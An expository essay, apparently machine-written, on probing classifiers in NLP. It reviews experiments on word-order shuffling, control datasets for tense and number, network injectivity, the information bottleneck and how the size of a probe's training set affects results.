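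A model trained on ordinary text without position embeddings, the vectors that mark each word's place, did far worse than the shuffled model and scored only 57.2% on PAWS. This was puzzling because positions should be of little use in scrambled text. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) argued in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* that the shuffling had left some order behind. RoBERTa splits many words into pieces, for instance "jumps" into "jump" and "s". Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before this split, so the pieces of each word stayed together in the right order. Short sentences also kept some of their original pairs of neighbouring words by chance.

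Ravishankar and colleagues trained linear probes to predict which of two words came first in an ordinary sentence. With 10,000 training examples, the probe was right 80.4% of the time for the ordinary model, 71.8% for the shuffled one and 50.2% for the one without position embeddings. The comparison has no untrained baseline, so part of the 71.8% may come from the positions in the input.

Their analysis of the position embeddings is more convincing. In small models, they found regular patterns even when they shuffled the pieces after the split. The patterns vanished when they scattered the words across the whole corpus, but reappeared when they drew random words from different distributions for short and long sentences. So a model could learn something about order from sentence length and word frequency alone.

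They also tested the models on harder tasks. The word-by-word model lost an average of 1.75 points on two of these, but 8.1 on a more context-sensitive group. In one example from that group, Sid explains a theory to Mark but "he couldn't convince him", and a reader needs the word order to tell who failed to convince whom. So the small losses Sinha and colleagues reported depend partly on the tasks they chose, as they themselves had suspected.

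Models may also perform well without word order because English is redundant. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) reports that shuffling the input lowered scores on nearly all GLUE tasks, but that the drop was small or absent when a language model first inferred the most likely order from the words. A model might therefore use word order when it is available and lose little when it isn't. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) re-tested ordinary and shuffled models on word analogies and again found only slight differences. It lists three possible explanations, none of which had been widely validated: the tasks don't require word order, the models don't rely on it heavily, or the shuffling leaves the essential order in place.

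## Can a property be decoded from a model whose task does not need it?

Shuffling did not fully remove word order from a model's training. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tried a cleaner method with tense and grammatical number. They left the sentences intact and selected training examples that all had the same tense, so that tense couldn't help the network with its task. A probe could still tell past from present in the trained network's representations with up to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

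They were questioning a habit in early probing papers of finding a relevant property in a representation and then assuming that the model relied on it. They list seven studies that reason this way, including one co-written by Belinkov himself. They also quote Conneau and colleagues' phrase "pinpoint the information a model is relying upon" as a statement of what probing is for, although Conneau and colleagues used it to explain why practical applications are hard to interpret.

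Ravichander and colleagues published the final version of their paper at a European computational linguistics conference in April 2021. The paper supports their claim that a probe can find a property the original task does not require. It gives much weaker support to their claim that networks learn such properties during training, because the information may have been there from the start.

### Making tense useless

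The original task was natural language inference, in which a network chooses one of three labels for a premise and a hypothesis. Given the premise "A woman played the guitar in the park", the hypothesis "A woman was outdoors" must be true (entailment), "Nobody played an instrument" must be false (contradiction), and "The woman earned some money" could be either (neutral). All four sentences are in the past tense, so tense doesn't help the network choose between the labels.

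Ravichander and colleagues built whole training sets with this feature. They started from MultiNLI, a collection with 392,702 training pairs, and used a parser to find the pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. They call the result a control dataset. If $T$ is the inference label and $L$ is the property, then

$$P(T \mid L) = P(T),$$

because $L$ has only one value and so carries no news about the label. They made two more control datasets in the same way, one with singular subjects and one with singular objects. In each case they fixed the value that kept the most data, which left 69,652 past-tense pairs, 102,452 with singular subjects and 43,178 with singular objects.

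A control dataset differs from Hewitt and Liang's control task, which leaves the network unchanged and trains the probe on randomly assigned labels. Belinkov writes the control dataset as $\mathcal{D}_{O,z}$, a version of the original dataset, and the control task's data as $\mathcal{D}_{P,\text{Rand}}$, a version of the probing dataset.

They trained four kinds of encoder on each control dataset. The simplest added up the vectors of the words in a sentence. The other three were BiLSTMs, which are LSTMs that process a sentence in both directions. One used the last state as the sentence vector, another used the average of all states, and the third used the maximum of each dimension across all states. Further layers combined the premise and hypothesis vectors and chose a label.

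An encoder might hold less information only because it had less training data, so Ravichander and colleagues trained a second set of encoders on equally large samples of ordinary MultiNLI, in which the property could vary. They froze all the encoders and used three of Conneau and colleagues' tasks to probe them for the tense of the main verb, whether its subject was singular or plural, and whether its object was singular or plural. No target word in the probe's test sentences was a target in its training sentences, so memorising that "walked" is past would not help it.

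### Removing the pre-trained word vectors

All these encoders began with GloVe vectors, which are static word embeddings already trained on a large body of text. A probe on such an encoder therefore measures the combined result of two training tasks, and the word vectors might account for most of the score. So Ravichander and colleagues repeated the experiment with random word vectors, which the network could adjust as it learned inference. These are the probing scores for the BiLSTM that averages its states.

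| Property | GloVe vectors, ordinary data | GloVe vectors, control dataset | Random vectors, ordinary data | Random vectors, control dataset |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tense | 82.93% | 82.79% | 63.75% | 63.07% |
| Subject number | 79.53% | 78.81% | 68.50% | 69.12% |
| Object number | 76.11% | 75.48% | 63.89% | 63.77% |

The majority baseline is 50% throughout. With GloVe vectors, the score was 0.14 points lower when the task did not need tense. Across all four encoders and three properties, the average drop was 0.8 points, and the score fell in ten of the twelve comparisons. Ravichander and colleagues give one figure per encoder, with no spread over repeated runs, so the control may have had a small real effect. But the effect was far too small to tell from the score which encoder needed tense for its task.

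The encoders had learned at least part of their task. On past-tense pairs from the development set, the averaging BiLSTM chose the right inference label 65.1% of the time after training on the control dataset and 63.5% after training on ordinary data. The majority baseline was 37.9%.

Replacing the pretrained word vectors with random ones changed probing accuracy far more than removing the task's need for the property did. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the averaging BiLSTM on all of MultiNLI, its probing accuracy for tense was 82.5% with GloVe vectors and 61.4% with random ones. The model trained from random vectors was also worse at its own task, with an inference accuracy of 63.3% compared with 70.1%.

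The two columns on the right come closest to isolating the effect of the inference task, since neither pre-trained vectors nor the usefulness of the property can explain the remaining probe accuracy. Ravichander and colleagues write that the properties are still encoded "to a large extent". That seems too strong for tense, where the probe beat guessing by 13 points.

### How complete was the control?

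The parser made mistakes. When Ravichander and colleagues applied their labelling rules to Conneau and colleagues' sentences, the two sets of labels agreed on 89.4% of sentences for tense, 87.8% for subject number and 88.2% for object number. If disagreements were independent across the two sentences of a pair, about a fifth of the past-tense pairs could contain a sentence whose reference label would be present tense.

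Some of the disagreements were probably due to errors in the reference labels. Conneau and colleagues had also produced their labels with a parser, and a manual check found 88% of them correct for subject number and 86.5% for object number, close to the 85% for tense. The labeling rules also differed, since Ravichander and colleagues counted "-ing" forms as present and participles such as "broken" as past, while Conneau and colleagues used neither rule. In any case, leftover variation in tense would help a network only if it correlated with the inference labels, and there is no particular reason to think it did.

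I'd give more weight to a different gap, because it would remain even with perfect labels.

The control holds a property constant only in the main clause. Take the premise "The boy fed the dogs" and the hypothesis "The boy fed one dog". Both have singular subjects, so the pair could belong to the singular-subject dataset, but a network must still distinguish "dogs" from "dog" to label it. A network that marks number on every noun would encode the subject's number as a by-product. Conneau and colleagues found that the subject's number was also the most common number among the nouns in 75.9% of their test sentences, and the object's in 78.7%, so a probe could do well from a general count of singular and plural nouns. The control datasets therefore remove the need for the number of one particular noun, but the task can still require the number of other nouns.

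Ravichander and colleagues don't establish that ordinary MultiNLI requires tense, and they concede that it is hard to determine which skills a real dataset requires. If a network can label ordinary pairs just as well without tense, then neither encoder in each comparison had a task that needed it, and similar probing scores are to be expected. The probe has still decoded a property that the task doesn't require. But the experiment can't support their broader claim that probing accuracy for a property can be similar "whether it is actually needed for the task or not", because that would require at least one task known to need the property.

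### An irrelevant letter

Ravichander and colleagues avoided these problems with an artificial task. The premise and hypothesis were strings of up to 30 letters, each starting with *a* or *b*, and the premise entailed the hypothesis if both started with the same letter. For example, *a* entails *ab* but not *ba*. They inserted the letter *c* into some strings, anywhere except at the beginning, and trained a probe to predict whether a string contained it.

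They used 20,000 training pairs and a BiLSTM with 200 hidden units, which solved the task perfectly. The probe was a multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer of 200 units. They trained it on separate strings in which *c* occurred at random, so it couldn't succeed by guessing *c* from the first letter.

The training data had four versions. The last column of the table gives the probe's lowest score when Ravichander and colleagues tried to suppress the information about *c*.

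| Version | Strings that contain *c* | Probe accuracy | Lowest accuracy under suppression |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Noise | A random half | 90.3% | 94.5% |
| Uncorrelated | Premises that start with *a* | 93.6% | 62.3% |
| Partial | All strings that start with *a* | 91.1% | 68.8% |
| Full | Both strings of every matching pair | 100% | 87.0% |

The majority baseline was 50.2%. Only the noise version is a clean test of an irrelevant property. In the full version, *c* reveals the answer, so the network could ignore the first letters. In the partial version, Ravichander and colleagues think the network must still check for an initial *b*, but by their description a missing *c* would reveal that just as well. In the uncorrelated version, *c* still reveals how the premise begins, which is half of the information the task requires. The 90.3% under pure noise is therefore much harder to explain away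 than the results on MultiNLI.

For the suppression, they added an adversary, a second classifier that tries to predict *c* from the representation while the encoder learns to make it fail. In effect the encoder minimises

$$L_{\text{task}} - \lambda L_{\text{adversary}},$$

where each $L$ is a cross-entropy loss and $\lambda$ sets how hard the encoder works against the adversary. If a network keeps its accuracy after the information has gone, the task evidently doesn't need that information. A failure to remove it proves little, since the method may simply be too weak.

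Adversarial training was too weak to remove *c* reliably here. In the noise version, the adversary did no better than guessing, but a new probe trained afterwards still recovered *c* at least 94.5% of the time at every setting of $\lambda$. In the uncorrelated version, the probe's score fell to 62.3% when $\lambda$ was 0.5 but was back at 99.1% when $\lambda$ was 1.5. Elazar and Goldberg had already reported in 2018 that information can survive this kind of training.

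Ravichander and colleagues also varied the size of the representation from 10 to 600 hidden units. Accuracy on the matching task stayed the same, but the probe decoded *c* less reliably from the smaller networks. They then tried probes with one or two layers of 10 to 1,000 units, and reported that suppression made *c* harder to extract in the noise version but not in the other three. Larger adversaries, with up to 10,000 units, sometimes lowered the probe's score, though the best size differed between versions.

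### Was the information there before training?

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* reports no untrained baseline in its main tables or its appendix. In a footnote, Ravichander and colleagues mention encoders with random weights but object that these fail to isolate the main task. That is a fair reason not to use random encoders instead of control datasets, but including them as an extra row in the tables would have shown how much a probe can decode before the network has learned anything about inference.

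Conneau and colleagues had already run that comparison on the same three probing tasks.

| Encoder | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BiLSTM, last state, untrained | 84.9% | 84.7% | 74.7% |
| BiLSTM, last state, trained on inference | 79.7% | 79.3% | 71.3% |
| BiLSTM, maximum, untrained | 89.2% | 85.8% | 81.9% |
| BiLSTM, maximum, trained on inference | 86.7% | 80.7% | 80.3% |
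| Convolutional, untrained | 78.2% | 72.2% | 70.9% |
| Convolutional, trained on inference | 81.3% | 77.5% | 74.4% |

Training on inference lowered all six BiLSTM scores but raised the convolutional encoder's, so the effect doesn't hold for every encoder. Conneau and colleagues also used different pre-trained word vectors and additional inference data. But Ravichander and colleagues tested BiLSTMs, and for those it is most likely that the word vectors supplied the information and training removed some of it.

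Their figures are consistent with that explanation. With GloVe vectors, the BiLSTM that keeps its last state scored 81.5% on subject number after training on 102,452 ordinary pairs, and 71.8% after training on all 392,702. In all nine comparisons between BiLSTMs, the score was lower with the full dataset, by 0.5 to 9.7 points. They don't comment on this pattern, but it suggests that the encoders in the main experiment, which had seen at most about a quarter of the data, still held much of the information from the GloVe vectors, whether or not it was useful for their task.

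Word content could also explain the scores with random word vectors. Conneau and colleagues' Naive Bayes baseline, which has no network and classifies a sentence only by how typical its words are of each class, scored 77.7% on tense, 68.9% on subject number and 64.0% on object number. The averaging BiLSTM with random vectors and a control dataset scored 63.1%, 69.1% and 63.8%. If its representation preserved only some trace of which words were in the sentence, the probe could still have reached those scores by learning the grammar from its own 100,000 labelled sentences.

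So the evidence supports only the claim that models don't remove properties they don't need, which is weaker than Ravichander and colleagues' claim that models "learn to encode" them. The same is true of the letter experiment, because a BiLSTM with random weights might well carry a trace of *c* to its last state, and nobody probed one.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used linear probes on image classifiers before and after training. They generated pictures in which shape, texture and colour varied independently, trained convolutional networks to classify one of these features, and probed for all three. Training made the classified feature easier to decode, unless decoding accuracy was already at its ceiling. The other two features became harder to decode than in the untrained network, but stayed above chance. In a second dataset, of large letters made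 of small ones, a probe on one layer of an untrained network could identify either the large or the small letter more than 60% of the time, where chance was 4.3%.

Hermann and Lampinen's result is better evidence for incidental encoding than the MultiNLI experiment, because they controlled the features exactly and had the right baseline. It also shows that training has some effect on information the task doesn't need. Comparing two trained encoders could easily miss that effect if their scores were equal.

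### Required and used

A control dataset settles whether a property could help with the task, but not whether the network uses it, in the sense that changing the property would change the output. Suppose an encoder trained only on past-tense pairs is given a pair in the present tense. Nothing in its training taught it to ignore the difference, so its answer might well shift. The encoder would then be using tense, although the task never required it. Ravichander and colleagues didn't run this test, and their results don't predict its outcome.

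A model can also fail to use information that its task requires, even when a probe can decode it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studied several large language models counting how often a letter occurs in a word. Probes recovered the count with over 80% accuracy at most layers, whether or not the model went on to give the right answer. Accuracy dropped below 80% at the last position of the prompt, from which the model predicts its answer. The paper concludes that the models encode the answer but fail to carry it through to the output.

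Later papers don't always distinguish between a property the task doesn't require and one the model doesn't use. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) cites Ravichander and colleagues for the point that probing can reveal features "that a model does not use for its task", but their experiments controlled whether the task required the features. They partly invite this reading by concluding that probing accuracy can't indicate which competencies a model relies on. That conclusion is correct, because a score that looks the same whether or not the task requires tense can't measure reliance on it. But it leaves open whether any particular encoder relied on tense.

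*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes three possibilities when a probe succeeds. The probe may pick up something that merely correlates with the property, later layers may never use what the probe decodes, or a powerful enough probe may exploit noise. The control datasets can't be used to distinguish these possibilities, because they change what the encoder's task needs but leave the probe and its data unchanged. Only an intervention can test whether later layers use the information.

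### Evidence from transformers

Ravichander and colleagues did not test a transformer, and nobody seems to have repeated their control-dataset experiment on one. *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model* (2020), one of a few similar studies, applied 68 probing tasks to BERT before and after fine-tuning. It found that BERT tended to encode the properties less precisely afterwards, which resembles the decline in the BiLSTMs. However, some of the 68 properties may have been useful for the new task, and the study reports that BERT did better on that task where it encoded them well.

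*Explaining the Explainer* (2026) studied transformers that take numerical data and write a formula to fit it. It identified a circuit, a set of components that accounts for a given behaviour, then trained probes on components inside and outside the circuit to predict the model's output. Accuracy was generally higher inside the circuit, but it was also high outside, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. The probed information was plainly relevant to the task, yet probes could find it even in components that the model apparently doesn't need for the behaviour. A high score on one component is therefore weak evidence of that component's role.

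It is also harder to say what a language model's task doesn't require. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) studied features that look redundant for predicting the next word or word piece. They traced the training signals behind such features in toy tasks, in a transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello, and in a small language model. Some features can arise from training on predictions further along in the text. A control dataset for such a model would have to make the property useless for every later prediction as well as the next one, which is much harder than choosing past-tense pairs for a three-way classification.

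## Why would a network keep information that its task does not need?

A network's input contains properties irrelevant to its task, and training may never remove them from the representation. Whether a simple probe can read a property that remains depends on the network's starting weights, what its training rewards and how complex the property is.

### The property is already in the input

Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the input, $\mathbf{h}$ the representation and $\mathbf{z}$ a property such as tense. The network computes $\mathbf{h}$ from $\mathbf{x}$ alone, so the data processing inequality applies:

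$$I(\mathbf{z};\mathbf{h}) \le I(\mathbf{z};\mathbf{x}).$$

Processing can lose information about tense but can't add any. If the network always maps different inputs to different representations, it loses none. Some function then recovers $\mathbf{x}$ from $\mathbf{h}$, and applying the inequality to that function gives $I(\mathbf{z};\mathbf{x}) \le I(\mathbf{z};\mathbf{h})$, so the two quantities are equal. Every property of the input therefore remains decodable in principle, including those the task does not need.

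In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues apply this argument to BERT. They assume that BERT never gives the same vector to two word occurrences, whether they are in different sentences or at different positions in one sentence. BERT's vectors for a sentence then contain exactly as much information about its syntax as the sentence itself does. They call the assumption mild because there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many possible vectors. This makes shared vectors seem unlikely but doesn't rule them out, since a network could in principle learn to map many sentences to the same vector.

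Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove a similar claim for decoder-only transformers, the GPT type, in which the vector at each position depends only on the text up to that point. "Injective" means that different inputs always give different outputs. Their theorem has four main assumptions:

- The vocabulary and the maximum length of a prompt are finite.
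- Every component is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that the common activation function GELU has and ReLU lacks.
- The initial weights come from a continuous random distribution.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Under these conditions, any two different prompts have different vectors at their last position, with probability one. The squared distance between the two vectors is a real-analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different vectors. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of giving them the same vector. They then show that training preserves this result, because a gradient step can't map a region that has volume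 into a set that has none.

The theorem as stated does not cover BERT or the LSTMs used in most early probing experiments. It also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore searched for collisions among 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none in any model or layer they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts' vectors was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. Rounding the weights of several models to four bits produced no collisions either.

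They also wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the vectors at one layer. It runs the model on candidates for the first token (a word or word piece), keeps the one whose vector matches, and then moves on to the next token. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long.

### Present but hard to read

This algorithm has an advantage over any probe because it can run the model on its own guesses. A probe has to learn the relation between vectors and labels from examples, and that relation may be very complicated. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an intercepted encrypted message. The message has high mutual information with the enemy's plan, no matter how much computation it would take to decrypt.

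A system can use information that no ordinary probe could find. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, give the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces another encrypted result, so the information stays hidden throughout the calculation. The method is too slow for many practical purposes, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such constraints push neural networks towards simpler formats.

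Pimentel and colleagues found a milder version of the same gap in their experiments. In theory, BERT's vector for a word holds at least as much information about the word's part of speech as a static vector does, because the word itself can be recovered from BERT's vector. Yet in six of eleven languages, their estimate of this information was lower for BERT than for static fastText vectors, by 0.13 bits in Turkish. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning the relevant functions from a finite training set.

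Nikolaou and colleagues write that if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". By the same reasoning, a successful probe doesn't show that the network did anything to preserve the property. Injectivity guarantees that the information is in every layer of every model the theorem covers, so it can't explain why some properties are much easier to decode than others.

### Random weights and borrowed word vectors

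Random weights often leave the input in a form that a simple probe can read. A random linear map with at least as many outputs as inputs is almost certainly reversible, and the reverse map is linear too. Reservoir computing uses a similar property by keeping the random weights of a recurrent network fixed and training only a linear readout on its states.

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) studied multilayer perceptrons with 32 binary inputs. Before any training, a linear probe on the second-to-last layer could identify the value of one chosen input with at least 98% accuracy. Hermann and Lampinen also studied image networks. Before training, colour was perfectly decodable from the last convolutional layer, shape was less decodable, and texture was the least decodable of the three.

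Pre-trained word vectors also give a network information before it learns its task. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced GloVe with random vectors, the probe's accuracy on tense dropped, which suggests that some of the tense information came from GloVe. BERT likewise starts fine-tuning with information about tense, because tense helps it predict masked verbs during pre-training, even if the later task doesn't need it.

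Little in training pushes the network to remove information it already has, because the usual loss depends only on the network's predictions. If the output layer can ignore the part of the representation that carries tense, erasing tense doesn't lower the loss. Limited capacity can change this, which may be why an irrelevant letter was harder to decode from the smaller networks of Ravichander and colleagues. Keeping extra information may even be useful. *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* (2023) argues that it seems better for generalization to keep any detail of the input that could help with classification, even if it is redundant.

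One of Hermann and Lampinen's comparisons suggests that much of a network's initial structure survives training. They measured how dissimilar each network's vectors were for every pair of images, then correlated these measurements between networks, a method called representational similarity analysis. A network trained on one task resembled an untrained network more than it resembled a network trained on a different task.

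### Correlation with something useful

A network may also keep an irrelevant property because it correlates with a relevant one. Hermann and Lampinen tested this by training image classifiers on one feature, such as shape, while a second feature, such as colour, matched it with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The second feature's decodability generally stayed at its level in an untrained network or fell below it, by about the same amount at most strengths of correlation. It rose slightly above that level only at 0.9. They had expected the second feature to become easier to decode as the correlation rose.

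Training didn't always preserve a feature, even one that perfectly predicted the label. When shape and colour each determined the label, AlexNet (an early convolutional network) favoured colour, which a probe could decode almost perfectly. Shape became harder to decode at two of the layers than before training, even though shape alone was enough to classify every image.

So correlation alone is a weak explanation, at least for image classifiers. The experiment doesn't test whether a network computes the irrelevant property as a by-product, which remains a plausible explanation for the subject-number results on MultiNLI.

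### Which irrelevant features survive

Hermann and Lampinen also compared features of different complexity. They gave a five-layer perceptron 32 binary inputs. Half of the inputs determined an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half determined a hard feature, which requires computing an exclusive-or or parity. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, while the easy feature's agreement varied from 50% (chance) to 100%.

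A probe decoded the easy feature fairly well even when it was useless for the task, but decoded the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it. Non-linear probes did little better. The individual inputs that determined an unused feature could still be decoded with about 80% accuracy. The network had kept the inputs needed to compute the hard feature without combining them, and the probes couldn't learn to combine them.

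In this experiment, successful decoding was decent evidence that the network used the hard feature, but almost no evidence that it used the easy one. Tense and number in English are probably closer to the easy feature, since a classifier given only the words in a sentence can predict them fairly well. A probe for a more complex property may be more informative, provided the probe couldn't have computed that property from simpler ones.

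The network also sometimes relied more on the easy feature when it agreed with the label less often than the hard feature did, for example 80% of the time compared with 90%.

### A feature can be used but barely visible

In a 2024 study, Lampinen and colleagues trained a four-layer perceptron on a task that required both kinds of feature, each reported through a separate output. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned to report both perfectly, including on new examples.

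Lampinen and colleagues (2025) then measured how much of the variance in the second-to-last layer each feature explained. They used a linear regression that predicts the activations from the feature, the reverse of what a probe does. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. A plot of the two directions with the most variance shows two clear clusters for the easy feature and almost no trace of the hard one.

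Learning order accounts for part of this difference, which narrowed when Lampinen and colleagues taught the network the hard feature first. The rest seems to arise because a hard feature can be computed in many ways, each with different intermediate results. The difference disappeared when they taught the hard feature first and also counted the variance due to every pattern of its four inputs. Features present in only 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half.

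The bias towards simple features was common but not universal. Transformers showed it near the output, while their encoders often favoured more structural features. ResNets, a type of convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers, favoured shape over colour in one experiment, although they learned shape more slowly. Perceptrons trained with the Adam optimizer and moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training) slightly favoured the hard features.

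The hard feature, though faint in the representations, was as important for the network's behaviour as the prominent one. Lampinen and colleagues computed the difference between the representations they predicted with and without each feature, then added or subtracted multiples of it. This flipped the network's answers about that feature, and affected its answers about the other only when the change was extremely large. Flipping the answers about the hard feature took a much smaller change.

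Representational similarity analysis can therefore mislead. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature, and unlike one trained only on the hard feature. Every feature in these experiments was relevant to the task, but the same bias could make a simple irrelevant property more prominent than a complex one that the network relies on.

### Does training compress the input?

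The information bottleneck theory of deep learning predicts that training will remove irrelevant information. According to this theory, a good representation keeps what the input reveals about the label $\mathbf{y}$ and discards the rest, so training should make

$$I(\mathbf{x};\mathbf{h}) - \beta I(\mathbf{h};\mathbf{y})$$

as small as possible, where $\beta$ sets the importance of the label. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported two phases of training. A layer's information about the input rises during a short fitting phase, then falls during a much longer compression phase. They connected the fall with the noise in gradient descent, which makes the weights drift almost at random once the error is small. They also argued that compression explains why deep networks generalize to new examples.

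Their network was small, with seven hidden layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 tanh units, according to *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022). Tanh flattens out at −1 and 1, whereas ReLU has no upper limit. Saxe and colleagues found this difference crucial, because their tanh networks had a compression phase and their ReLU networks did not, as *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) reports. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the ReLU networks still generalized well. Compression-like behaviour also appeared when every training step used the full dataset, which removes the sampling noise that was supposed to cause it.

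Mutual information is also a problematic measure of compression. If a network receives one of 4,096 equally likely inputs and never maps two of them to the same vector, then $I(\mathbf{x};\mathbf{h})$ is 12 bits at every layer and every step of training, so no compression is possible. With continuous inputs, $I(\mathbf{x};\mathbf{h})$ can be infinite.

The 2017 curves could fall because Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had sorted each neuron's activations into bins before measuring the information. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits this point to Goldfeld and colleagues. If one bin runs from 0.9 to 1.0, it holds activations of both 0.91 and 0.99, and the estimate treats them as identical. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) therefore describes such estimates as tracking how activations cluster.

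This removes most of the conflict with injectivity. Representations can lie so close together that a probe with limited data has trouble telling them apart, even though each input still has its own vector.

Researchers still disagree about how generally this clustering happens. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) found that compression doesn't require an activation function that flattens out, though the amount varied greatly with the initial weights. Penalizing large weights increased compression, so some common training methods do push a network to discard detail. Only compression in the last layer correlated positively with generalization. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports no compression phase in standard convolutional networks, even with tanh. *Layer-wise Input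 Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2019 finding that ReLU networks can compress when the input mixes relevant and irrelevant information, the situation most similar to a probing experiment.

Hermann and Lampinen's image classifiers partly suppressed irrelevant features. For probing, this is better evidence than any of these curves, because Hermann and Lampinen measured decodability directly. In AlexNet, the irrelevant features became less decodable from layer to layer towards the output. The untrained network showed the same decline, so training can't be the only cause.

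## How much does the size of the probe's training set matter?

With enough labelled examples, a probe on an untrained network can score almost as well as a probe on a trained one. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, compared an untrained LSTM with their largest language model on part-of-speech tagging. The untrained network was about 3 points behind when the probes were trained on all the labelled data and about 15 points behind when they were trained on 1% of it, although the networks themselves did not change. Changing only the size of the probe's training set also reversed the ranking of some networks.

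### Four original tasks and an untrained network

Zhang and Bowman wanted to know which original task teaches a network most about syntax. Earlier comparisons had often used a different body of text for each task, so they kept the genre and the architecture constant. They trained LSTMs on four tasks:

- language modelling, or predicting the next word
- translation from English to German
- skip-thought, here predicting the next sentence
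- autoencoding, or reproducing the input sentence

Zhang and Bowman trained the networks on between 1 million and 63 million sentences, except for the translation networks, which had at most 5 million. Most of the encoders read a sentence in both directions. For language modelling, they trained a forward and a backward model separately and joined their hidden states. They also tested a larger forward-only model. The untrained baseline was an LSTM with random weights between −0.1 and 0.1.

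The probe was a multilayer perceptron with one intermediate layer of 1,000 units that received one word's hidden state at a time. The labels came from a collection of about 50,000 newspaper sentences, some of which were held out for testing. Each probe was trained on all the training sentences, on 10% of them and on 1%, which was fewer than 500 sentences.

The two probing tasks were part-of-speech tagging, with 45 tags, and supertagging in combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), with 1,327. A CCG supertag describes how a word combines with its neighbours. In "Soon she was running the office", the word "the" has the supertag NP/N, which means that it combines with a noun on its right to form a noun phrase. "Running" has the supertag (S\NP)/NP, which means that it combines with a noun phrase on its right ("the office") and then with another on its left to form a sentence. A correct sequence of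 supertags leaves few possible parses.

Zhang and Bowman also calculated a baseline that needs no network and gives each word its most frequent tag in the probe's training set. The table shows the accuracy of each encoder's best layer, with the encoder trained on the largest training set for its original task. For translation, skip-thought and autoencoding, the results are from the versions with attention.

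| Encoder | Part of speech, all data | 10% | 1% | Supertags, all data | 10% | 1% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Language model, both directions | 96.9% | 96.1% | 94.8% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 83.9% |
| Language model, forward only | 95.4% | 94.4% | 93.3% | 84.9% | 82.3% | 76.2% |
| Translation | 96.0% | 94.8% | 92.9% | 92.2% | 88.9% | 81.2% |
| Skip-thought | 95.5% | 94.0% | 90.2% | 90.1% | 86.0% | 78.1% |
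| Autoencoder | 91.8% | 88.9% | 81.5% | 83.2% | 77.3% | 66.8% |
| Untrained | 93.8% | 90.6% | 79.5% | 85.4% | 77.0% | 62.0% |
| Most frequent tag for each word | 89.9% | 88.6% | 81.8% | 71.6% | 68.3% | 62.3% |

When the probe was trained on all the data, the untrained network beat all eight autoencoders on both tasks. When the probe was trained on only 1% of the data, the untrained network lost to all eight and fell below the most-frequent-tag baseline. A researcher might therefore conclude from the large probing set alone that autoencoding destroys syntactic information, or from the small set alone that it teaches some.

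With 10% of the probe's training data, the ranking also depended on the probing task. Seven of the eight autoencoders beat the untrained network on supertags, but on part of speech the untrained network scored 90.6% and the best autoencoder 90.3%. Zhang and Bowman write that the autoencoders were already ahead at this size, but their figures support this only for supertags.

The forward-only language model showed a larger reversal. On supertags, it was half a point behind the untrained network when the probe was trained on all the data, and 14 points ahead when the probe was trained on 1% of it. The untrained network's one advantage was that it read the words on both sides, which helps because a supertag often depends on what comes next. The probe apparently needed many examples to use that advantage.

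The paper's main finding does not depend on the size of the probe's training set. Bidirectional language models beat translation encoders at all three sizes, even when both had trained on the same amount of text.

### What the probe lacks with 1% of the data

Part of the gap at 1% already appears in the word vectors that each network receives as input. These vectors contain no information about context, so this part of the gap has little to do with sentence structure. Zhang and Bowman also probed the vectors for part of speech. With all the training data, the language model's vectors scored 90.6% and the untrained network's scored about 90.2%. With 1% of the data, they scored 89.7% and 79.5%, so word vectors alone could account for roughly ten of the 15 points between the two networks.

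A likely reason is that training the network gives similar words similar vectors. A probe that has learned the tag of "table" can then predict the tag of "chair" even if "chair" wasn't in the probe's training set. In an untrained network, each word's vector is arbitrary, so the probe has to learn each word separately, and many words never occur in a training set of 500 sentences.

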